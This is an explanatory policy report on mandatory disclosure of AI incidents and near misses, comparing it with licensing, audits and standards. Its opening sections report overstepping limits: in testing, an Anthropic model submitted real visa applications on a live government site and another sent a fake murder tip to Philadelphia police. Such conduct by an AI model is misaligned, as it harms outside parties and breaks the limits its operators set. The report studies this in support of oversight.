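# Mandatory disclosure of AI incidents and near misses: why it is easier to implement than other rules, and how well it works

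## What is a duty to disclose AI incidents and near misses?

A duty to disclose AI incidents is a legal requirement that a company tell a regulator, the public or both when one of its AI systems has caused harm. Some versions also cover near misses, where harm could have occurred but did not. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices in the United States are already subject to similar rules, and the European Union, California and New York have enacted AI versions. Some legal scholars argue that governments can impose such a duty more easily than they can license AI developers, audit them or set safety standards. Whether the resulting reports make AI safer is a separate question.

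In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed two events that a duty like this might cover. In one, a model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the practice copy failed to load, and the model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. A State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were never hacked.

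*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (ABC News, 2026) describes the other event, which began with a looser instruction. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of those pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form as though it might know something about one of the killings. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

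In the Philadelphia police case, the model submitted the fake murder tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police department objected to both intervals together, calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

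A reporting deadline usually governs only the second interval, from discovery to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving developers of the most capable models at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report the tip by 29 September, eight days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. That would take a separate duty to monitor what models do, and without one, a company that looks less carefully also has less to report. The term "under-reporting" usually covers both events that nobody detects and events that a company hides, because the regulator hears of neither.

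### Incidents and near misses

In plain usage, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to real harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both of Anthropic's cases look like near misses, though this is arguable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as "minimal", but somebody at the police department still had to search the records and answer for a false statement about a homicide. Whether such a case is an incident or a near miss depends on how small a harm counts.

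*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts near misses and harm at the end of a sequence. The sequence starts with a hazard, a condition of the system that could lead to trouble. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the system meets an outside environment in which the hazard matters. A situation can then produce an event, which is either a near miss or a harm event.

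The visa case fits the sequence well. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to what it calls persistence, Claude's tendency to work around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. That tendency is the hazard, and a broken practice form combined with access to the live internet created a situation in which it could cause harm. The submitted applications were the near miss. Harm would have followed if, for example, officials had spent weeks processing them or had delayed a real applicant.

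The earlier in the sequence a disclosure duty begins, the more events a regulator can learn from, because harmless events far outnumber harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and the ratio may well differ. If it is similar, a duty to disclose only actual harm would miss most of the warnings.

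There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim found none as of July 2025, and they use the term more broadly than the plain usage above, counting near misses as incidents. Later definitions do not depend on harm at all. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). If an attacker steered the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions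 in a page it reads, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly define a near miss as an occurrence that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Because the narrow escape is from loss of control, a near miss may be far from causing any injury or financial loss.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident because the operator told the model to work in a practice environment and it crossed into a real one. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on random websites and perform them, so whether sending the form was "uninstructed" depends on how one reads that very open instruction.

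A third approach ties the definition to the developer's own safety argument. Under the 24-hour proposal, companies would prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, and any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. A laboratory result could qualify even if it harmed no one outside the laboratory. The false tip would qualify only if it weakened one of the company's claims, such as a claim that its tests could not reach the public.

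The same event can count as an incident, a near miss or nothing reportable, depending on whose definitions apply. Legislators have added their own terms: "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incident" in the California and New York laws.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Lawmakers have to decide more than the definition. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and rail, and sorted their features into seven dimensions, such as who files reports, who receives them and what the recipient does next. The table slightly rearranges their scheme and adds the deadline. It lists the parts that any duty needs and shows how each one applies to the police tip.

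| Part of the duty | What lawmakers must decide | The Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer, a business that uses the model, an employee, a user or a victim | Anthropic, which had both built the model and run the test |
| Reporting threshold | How serious an event must be, and whether near misses count | Doubtful under a test of harm; arguable under a test of control |
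| Deadline | How long the reporter has, and from what moment | Nine days from discovery, 81 from the event |
| Recipient | A regulator, another agency, the people affected or the public | The police and the White House |
| Confidentiality | Who may see the report and who may know its source | Anthropic's public account left out the department's name; the police identified themselves |
| Penalty | What a company faces for reporting late or not at all | None announced |
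| What happens to the report | Filing, analysis, investigation, sharing with other companies or enforcement | Anthropic and the police met the next day; the company had ended the test process and added a validation step for later tests |

The first row was simple here because one company held nearly all the facts. Often no single company will. A developer may sell access to its model to a business that builds a product, and only that business's customers may see the product fail. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A duty that binds only the developer will miss any failure that nobody reports back to it.

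Lawmakers can define the threshold for reporting by types of event, by outcomes such as death or serious injury, or by behaviours and breaches of procedure. A low threshold can overwhelm the agency with reports of little use, and companies can interpret a vague one to exclude their own cases.

Shorter deadlines produce faster but less accurate reports, since a company rarely understands a failure on the day it finds one. For severe events, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller account later. Anthropic could have sent the police a few lines on 28 September and explained the cause in October.

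Penalties depend on what the reports are for. Regulators may want to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and Wei and Heim find that few systems do both. People who expect a fine for reporting a mistake have a reason to keep quiet. Regulators can address this with a safe harbour, a legal promise of reduced or no penalties for people who report or investigate in good faith. They can also separate the two aims, with one reporting channel for learning and another for enforcement. Wei and Heim describe wide agreement in the safety literature that companies and individuals should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since nobody was hurt.

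Follow-up, the last row of the table, gets less attention than the deadline but arguably matters more, because a report has no effect unless someone acts on it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed a standard set of contents for every report so that an agency can compare events, and CSET also recommends an independent body to investigate the significant ones. In the police case, Anthropic did the follow-up itself. The Straits Times reported that, besides changing the test, the company switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

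### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Incident reporting and public disclosure are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. It distinguishes this from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices.

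Anthropic did all three, in different detail. It told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and published its own report on 9 October, having also briefed the White House by then. Anthropic said in the report that it had withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that it had cut other details for the same reason. A regulator with a right to the full account would have learned what the public report left out.

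That gap can be useful. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those facts can help prevent a repeat, but they help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Confidential reporting protects candour, but customers, investors and outside researchers cannot respond to events they never hear about. A disclosure duty can therefore work through a regulator's powers or through public pressure, and evidence that one route works does not show that the other does.

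### Mandatory and voluntary schemes

Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary, regardless of who sees the reports. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* distinguishes mandatory reporting, in which regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, from voluntary reporting, in which individuals and groups are encouraged to report but don't have to. It adds citizen reporting, a form of voluntary reporting by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. CSET recommends using all three together, so that voluntary reports can cover incidents outside the legal mandate. Wei and Heim found a similar division in other industries, where mandates generally cover severe harm and near-miss reporting is more often voluntary.

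The US government's response to Anthropic's disclosures fell somewhere between the two. On 9 October the leaders of the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that the process was "not optional". The full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but cites no statute and states no penalty. A week later the three agencies issued their practices, which are voluntary as written. By then, Hoefer writes, the task force had put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches and other incidents. A company may find it hard to refuse an instruction from the White House, but this one lacks several parts of a legal duty: a threshold, a fixed deadline and a consequence for silence.

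### The alternatives

Governments have other ways to oversee AI developers, and five of them serve as the usual comparisons.

- **Registration** requires a developer to give the government basic facts about itself and its systems, such as who trained a model and for what use.
- **Licensing** forbids a developer to train or release certain systems until an authority has given permission, which the authority can later withdraw.
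- **Audits** are examinations in which someone outside the team responsible checks a system or a company's practices against set criteria.
- **Mandatory safety standards** are technical or organisational requirements that developers must meet by law, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- **Voluntary standards** contain requirements of the same sort, but a developer that ignores them breaks no law unless a contract or another rule makes them binding.

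## Why is a disclosure duty easier to set up than other rules?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways for the US government to regulate AI. They considered technical feasibility, meaning whether engineers have agreed methods for doing what a rule demands, and institutional feasibility, meaning whether the government has the people, expertise and authority to carry the rule out. They found serious problems with all four approaches, but called disclosure "rather simple" beside the others. Their first recommendation is adverse event reporting, the usual name for incident reporting in medicine.

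### Less expertise and less agreement

Guha and colleagues contrast disclosure with command-and-control regulation, in which an agency gives companies strict instructions and penalises those that do not follow them. To write such instructions for AI, an agency needs detailed knowledge of which designs, tests or safeguards make a system safe enough. For a disclosure rule, it has to decide what information it wants and how companies should supply it. The companies then collect, store and make available the information. An agency that knows little about language models can ask for everything "relevant" or "material" and leave companies to work out what that covers.

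Officials can require companies to disclose incidents without foreseeing how they will happen. For example, a Claude model submitted visa applications during testing. To write a safety standard that prevented this, an official would have had to foresee that a practice form might fail to load and that the model might then look for the real one. Under a reporting duty, the official would only have had to ask for cases in which a model acted outside its test environment, and Anthropic would have supplied the details nobody foresaw.

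Disclosure also needs less agreement among lawmakers. The article gives the example of police use of facial recognition. To ban it, lawmakers must broadly agree that its harms outweigh its benefits, but to make police departments disclose that they use it, they only need to agree that this information is relevant to the public. The same should be roughly true for frontier AI. A legislator who fears a catastrophe and one who thinks the fear is overblown can both vote to find out how often models misbehave, and each may expect the reports to show that the other is wrong.

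Guha and colleagues say that disclosure attracts broader political coalitions, citing a book by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider subtitled *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. The subtitle suggests a less flattering explanation, that people who disagree about what to do can agree on disclosure because it settles so little. Guha and colleagues partly accept this, warning that disclosure can be politically palatable while providing no direct action or redress.

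The federal government has imposed a disclosure duty on itself, with mixed results. In 2020 an executive order required agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. The order needed no vote in Congress and no new regulator, but at best half of the agencies known to use AI published an inventory. An earlier attempt to compile such a list had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year, partly because officials disagreed about what counted as AI. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI, and the Department of Homeland Security added the system to its inventory only after academics pointed out the omission. A regulator needs less expertise if it leaves the definitions to the organisations making the disclosures, but they may then decide doubtful cases in their own favour.

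Some kinds of disclosure are also harder than others. Guha and colleagues point out that a rule can require information nobody has, such as a full explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. A rule can also require predictions. Federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments call for developers to "outline potential impacts or risks", which they may be unable to predict reliably. An incident report mostly covers past events, so the company can usually say what the model did and when. The cause may still be as hard to establish as any other fact about a model's inner workings.

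### Why the company can find out more cheaply

The argument for making the company report incidents and near misses is that it can document them more easily than outsiders can. A developer that runs its own model can keep records of the instructions the model received, the pages it opened and the forms it sent. An outsider sees only the results, and often cannot tell that an AI system produced them.

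A duty to report gives the task of finding incidents to the party that can do it most easily. In the case of the false murder tip, nothing in the message showed the Philadelphia police that a model had written it. To find out, they would have had to investigate every odd message on the site and then get Anthropic's help to trace the source. Anthropic could search its own records for occasions when a model had submitted a form on a live website. Law and economics scholars have long made a similar argument about accidents, that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

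*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues that the government starts from a much weaker position than AI companies because it has little expertise of its own, it has poor visibility into proprietary systems, and companies use trade secrecy. Existing disclosures to financial regulators do not help much, because companies describe AI risks to investors in general terms and sometimes exaggerate what their AI can do. An incident report leaves less room for vagueness and exaggeration because a specific event triggers it, whereas a quarterly filing contains the company's own assessment of its risks.

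The expert group that advised California on frontier AI in 2025 said that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes, so the added cost is mainly that of sharing it. The group also said that a company bears the cost of reporting only when it has something to report.

Suppose an agency oversees 100 AI systems, and one in twenty causes a reportable harm each year. If the agency licenses the systems, it has to examine all 100 before release. If it relies on incident reports, it receives five a year. But if the duty also covers near misses, and these are 300 times as common as harms, the upper end of the estimate that Wei and Heim cite, the agency would receive another 1,500 reports. Each would take less work than a licence application, but how much work the agency saves overall depends on the reporting threshold.

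The cost advantage also disappears when the company does not have the records. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) lets other people run it on their own computers and may never learn what happens there. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may see the failures but lack the expertise to explain them. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore require the core developers to report, because they understand the systems best, and invite voluntary reports from the businesses and people who use the systems.

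### What an agency needs before the first day

Licensing, audits and the other alternatives all require preparation before they can start. The table lists the minimum preparation each one needs, based largely on the obstacles that Guha and colleagues describe.

| Measure | What the agency must define | What it must build | Whom it must have on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Which events to report, who reports them, by when and in what detail | A reporting form and secure storage | People to receive reports and pass them to the right place |
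| Registration | Which developers or systems to include, and when they must update their entries | A register and a filing process | People to process entries and pursue missing ones |
| Licensing | Which systems need a licence, what they must prove, and when an update needs fresh approval | A process for applications, reviews, renewals and withdrawals, perhaps in a new agency | Specialists who can judge a system before its release |
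| Audits | What auditors measure, against which criteria, and who counts as independent | Rules on access to company data, and a way to oversee auditors | Government auditors, or people who can supervise private ones |
| Mandatory standards | The technical requirements themselves | A process for writing and revising them, and a way to check compliance | Engineers who can write the standards and people who can check compliance |

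Licensing requires the most preparation. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on the same research, estimates that a dedicated agency and clear criteria would take "months, if not years" to establish. Licensing has worked for some AI products. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995. But the FDA already had an approval process for devices, and most of these products do one narrow job. A general-purpose model is harder to test because it has no single use that a test could imitate, the way a crash test imitates real car accidents. Its developer may also change it so often that regulators would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

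New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools shows how much work audits need. The requirement was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. The final rule, published that April, specified which measures of bias to calculate, but people still disagreed about what some of the requirements meant.

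Standards can take far longer. The FBI and the forerunner of today's NIST began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, and one that allowed different scanners to work together followed in 1993. US airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints from travellers until 2008 or later. AI standards may not take forty years, but even if one takes three, the systems it covers could be out of use by the time it is finished. Guha and colleagues also cite an estimate that sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year.

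Registration may be almost as light a burden for an agency as incident reporting, but it is hard to decide which systems to include. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to apply, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Basing the threshold on dangerous capabilities is closer to the real concern, but those capabilities are hard to measure and can change when someone gives the model new tools.

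However, incident reporting may need a simple register. Guha and colleagues note that without one, regulators may struggle to tell which system a report concerns, whether it is still in use and which developer to contact. If three companies sell products built on the same model, reports about all three could look unrelated. The incident-reporting row of the table is short partly because it is based on the assumption that someone else has solved this problem.

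Audits aren't always expensive for the government either. A Stanford HAI brief lists both audits by outside firms, with government oversight, and adverse event reporting as ways to learn about AI risks without greatly increasing the state's capacity. The private firms would do most of the auditing. But few qualified, independent AI auditors existed when the brief was published, whereas any developer can fill in a form about its own model.

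Staffing needs matter a lot when comparing these rules because agencies have few people to spare. In the 2024 financial year, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million. Gailmard and colleagues compare this with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic. They argue that licensing, auditing and active monitoring all need money up front, and that a government short of funds may never provide it.

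They also suggest using existing reporting systems, such as those run by the FDA, the road safety regulator NHTSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. A hospital could report a faulty AI device through the FDA, and aviation incidents involving AI could go into the confidential scheme that NASA runs for pilots and controllers. An agency would then have much less to build. This approach works less well for general-purpose models. If a model under test sends a false tip to the police, for example, the incident does not clearly belong in a system for medical devices or aircraft.

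### How precisely the rule must define an incident

Gailmard and colleagues, who reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared the design of 11 such systems, conclude that an incident reporting system should start with a clear and narrow list of serious events, so that minor reports do not bury the important ones. The California expert group reached much the same conclusion, although it also wanted criteria broad enough to catch risks that nobody had anticipated. Starting with a narrow list is in some tension with the simplest version of the argument for disclosure rules, which is that they are easy to set up because they can cover anything "relevant" or "material".

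These sources are not fully independent. Lawrence, Gailmard and Daniel Ho co-wrote both the law review article and the later paper on adverse events. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the law review article, helped lead the California group. Their shared support for incident reporting therefore counts for less than agreement among separate teams would. But the overlap makes their advice to define incidents narrowly more interesting, because that advice qualifies a claim some of them had made themselves.

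A vague term can work where people outside the agency are willing to enforce it. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose "material" information, and shareholders can sue over an omission. Analysts study the filings and turn them into advice that ordinary investors can use. Guha and colleagues report that sceptics of disclosure attribute much of its success in securities markets to these conditions. If an AI developer leaves out an incident, there may be no plaintiff who knows it happened. The agency then has to define the threshold clearly enough for the company to recognise a reportable event, which takes some of the expertise that disclosure was supposed to make unnecessary.

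A disclosure duty is easier to set up than a licensing system, mainly because mistakes in its design do less harm. If a reporting threshold is badly drawn, the agency receives too many reports or too few and can change the rule, whereas a badly drawn licensing test may keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through. California's legislature, for example, has amended the state's data breach law several times to add new kinds of sensitive information, including biometric identifiers such as fingerprints.

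The agency also does not have to list every danger in advance. A safety standard covers the hazards its authors thought of, but a rule requiring reports of any event that causes death or serious injury will also catch new kinds of failure, provided somebody notices them and connects them with the AI system.

### Easier to enact, to set up and to run

A rule can be easier to enact, because fewer people have to change their minds before it can pass; easier to set up, because the agency has less to do between the vote and the first day of operation; or easier to run, because it costs less each year afterwards. The table compares how easy the rules are to set up. Guha and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether Congress could pass any of these measures, although their point about agreement among lawmakers is about enactment. They are much less optimistic about running costs, since checking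 that disclosures are accurate can take substantial resources.

Two California bills offer a rough test of whether disclosure is easier to enact. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an independent auditor every year, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which contains none of those three requirements. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is lower than the ceiling in SB 1047, where the most serious penalties were tied to a model's training cost.

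California's AI safety law kept incident reporting from SB 1047, with a standard deadline longer than that bill's 72 hours. It also kept protection for employees who raise safety concerns and a plan for a public computing cluster. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must still publish a document on how they manage the most serious risks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions and that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

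The pattern fits the argument quite well. The provisions that were dropped would have required somebody to judge whether a model was safe or to intervene if it was not, while most of those that survived produce information. But SB 1047 also included incident reporting and was still vetoed. The industry and the governor were evidently willing to accept reporting, but that does not show that reporting made the law possible.

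Newsom's stated reasons for the veto further complicate the comparison. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. SB 53 also selects developers by the computing power they use in training, so its narrower list of duties cannot have answered that objection. After the veto, Newsom also asked the expert group for advice, and its report recommended adverse event reporting and greater transparency. Wiener could then present a bill that followed recommendations the governor had requested. Two bills in one state are too few to separate the effect of those recommendations from the effect of dropping the stricter duties.

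In drug regulation, however, a more demanding rule came before the disclosure duty. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the federal government did not require drug companies to report adverse reactions until 1962. The stricter rule apparently passed first because the deaths had produced the agreement that lawmakers usually lack. Disclosure may therefore be easier to enact mainly when people still disagree about how dangerous a product is, as they largely do about AI now.

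Even a disclosure duty can still be hard to enact. When Gailmard and colleagues published their paper in 2025, Congress had not passed any bill containing adverse event reporting for AI, although Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included it in a bipartisan framework. Some disclosure rules may not need Congress, since several agencies already have powers over unsafe products that contain AI, but a general duty on frontier developers is harder to fit into those powers.

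There is also a risk that lawmakers will win agreement by asking for very little information. The California expert group gives tobacco as a warning. The first US rule, in 1966, required cigarette packets to state that smoking may be hazardous to health. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm, but they lobbied for that single line in place of a stronger warning. A law like this is easy to pass and obey, but it lets companies keep most of what they know to themselves.

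### Whether the argument covers confidential reports

Guha and colleagues define disclosure as giving information to the public. They generally use "registration" for requirements that companies give information to the government. Many incident reporting schemes send reports to an agency that keeps some or all of them confidential, so these schemes only partly count as disclosure, the category that Guha and colleagues describe as easy.

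The article treats adverse event reporting as both disclosure and registration. Its chapter on disclosure says that such reports could promote public transparency and cites the FDA's public database of suspected side effects. Its chapter on registration describes how medical device manufacturers must register with the FDA and then report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA uses those reports to monitor products and also publishes information from them. A report that an agency keeps private is closer to registration alone.

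A disclosure duty shifts the work of establishing the facts to the company, whether the report is confidential or public. Anthropic would have searched the same records and established the same facts for either kind of report. Confidentiality may make the duty easier to agree on. Companies often object that disclosure could reveal trade secrets to competitors or weaknesses to attackers, and these risks are smaller if only a regulator reads the report and can keep it secure.

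American law may be another reason to keep reports confidential, or at least to limit what companies must disclose. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The California expert group notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and isn't too burdensome. An account of what a model did and when should meet that test more easily than a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is.

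When companies publish their reports, journalists, researchers, customers and competitors can all examine them, so the agency does not have to find every pattern itself. If the reports are confidential, the agency has to do this work alone. Guha and colleagues raise the same concern about registration, asking whether regulators have the capacity to maintain the system. They think registration is most useful when the information feeds into a decision that the government has to make. An agency with a form, a database and two employees could quickly start collecting confidential reports, but it might have nobody able to recognise that four of them described the same fault.

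Existing systems offer little evidence about a scheme that gives the public no access. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give some access, although a few release only summaries or reports with the names removed. NASA's aviation scheme, for example, publishes anonymised accounts that airlines and researchers can study.

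## What work does the duty leave for the regulator?

The company does much of the work of an incident report, but the agency has to decide what to ask for and act on the answers. Guha and colleagues call disclosure simple compared with licensing or auditing, but they warn that accurate disclosures may be hard to get even when the duty is easy to write. The table splits the work into six steps. Its staffing column is a rough estimate based on reporting systems in cybersecurity and banking and on research about AI incidents.

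| Step | What the agency does | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to ask for | Defines a reportable event and designs the form | Engineers who know what records AI systems can keep, and lawyers who can draft a rule |
| Receiving | Takes in reports, stores them safely and answers companies' questions | Security specialists and administrators |
| Sorting | Separates urgent reports from minor ones and matches duplicates | Analysts who can judge how serious an AI failure is, some of them on call |
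| Checking | Looks for errors and for events that nobody reported | Auditors or inspectors, and people who can handle tips from whistleblowers |
| Finding causes | Compares reports to find shared faults and trends | Statisticians, and specialists in the kind of product involved |
| Acting | Warns other companies, demands changes or imposes penalties | Investigators, lawyers and officials with legal authority |

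### Deciding what to ask for

A rule that asks for everything "relevant" is quick to write, but Guha and colleagues note that some scholars think good disclosure rules are neither cheap nor easy. Officials may not know what to request if they know little about the systems companies are building. A New York City task force on automated decisions got stuck at an earlier step, deciding which systems to cover. City officials worried that regulations would apply to "every calculator and Excel document".

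AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and can use software tools, make the form harder to design. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain after someone attacks an agent. Investigators may need only the input and output of a simpler AI system, but for an agent they may need the messages it received, the tools it used, everything it read from or wrote to its memory, and any tasks it passed to other agents. The same details would help with failures that involve no attacker. For example, a useful report on Anthropic's visa applications would identify the step where the practice form failed and the step where the model opened the real one.

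Companies can report these details only if they recorded them. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but does not specify that they must cover tool use or changes to memory. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that six months may pass before anyone notices an attack that built up gradually. The agency therefore has to decide long before an incident what it will want to know.

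The regulator also has to decide how to count incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The visa case could count as one incident with one cause, two incidents in different months, or 20 incidents, one for each application.

The US government has spent more than four years on decisions like these for cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require many companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Congress gave CISA two years to propose a detailed rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

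CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved the date to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security then delayed meetings with industry, and by July the agency was aiming for September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

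Much of the dispute arose because the rule was hard to write, though the funding lapse was unrelated to that difficulty. Companies objected that the rule would cover too many businesses, overlap with other reporting rules and flood CISA with low-impact reports because of how it defined a reportable incident, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A rule for frontier AI should take less time because it would cover far fewer companies. But AI regulators don't have an established vocabulary for describing AI failures, while cybersecurity officials already had one for attacks.

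### Receiving and sorting reports

CISA's estimate for its proposed cyber incident reporting rule gives some idea of what a large reporting system costs. The total is $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the rule could affect 316,244 organisations and that CISA expected 210,525 reports over 11 years, including follow-up reports. That is about 52 reports a day, at a federal cost of about $5,700 each. This average covers the whole programme, so one extra report would presumably cost less.

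At $5,700 per report, the US AI Safety Institute's entire 2024 budget of $10 million would have covered about 1,750 reports. An AI agency might spend less per report because it would deal with a few developers it knows well, or more because people who can interpret an agent's logs are scarce and AI companies also want to hire them. Even CISA, which has handled cyber incidents for years, had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 while it was finishing the CIRCIA rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

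The agency also has to protect what it receives. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted experts, some of whom worried that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A regulator that collected the details Anthropic withheld from its public account, and similar details from other companies, would hold a long list of weaknesses, some of which might still be unfixed.

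The regulator has to decide how urgent each report is. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI industry has no standard way to classify incidents, so severity ratings are hard to compare across companies. One developer might call an event critical while another calls a similar one an ordinary fault. The agency's analysts would then have to read both accounts and judge for themselves, which becomes much harder if companies send too many reports.

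### How fear of penalties can produce too many reports

Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. The authorities use these reports to choose what to investigate, and can fine a bank that fails to file one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model of this arrangement to show how larger fines can make the reports less useful.

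1. A customer makes a transfer, which may or may not be money laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the transfer looks suspicious, but this signal is sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report does not convey how suspicious the transfer looked.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
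5. If the government finds money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal transfer.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are money laundering, and its monitoring is right 90% of the time. It will flag nine of the 10 criminal transfers and, by mistake, 99 of the 990 legal ones. If the bank reports only those 108, one report in 12 involves money laundering, about eight times the rate investigators would find by choosing transfers at random. If it reports all 1,000, the rate falls to one in 100, and the reports don't help investigators decide which transfers to examine.

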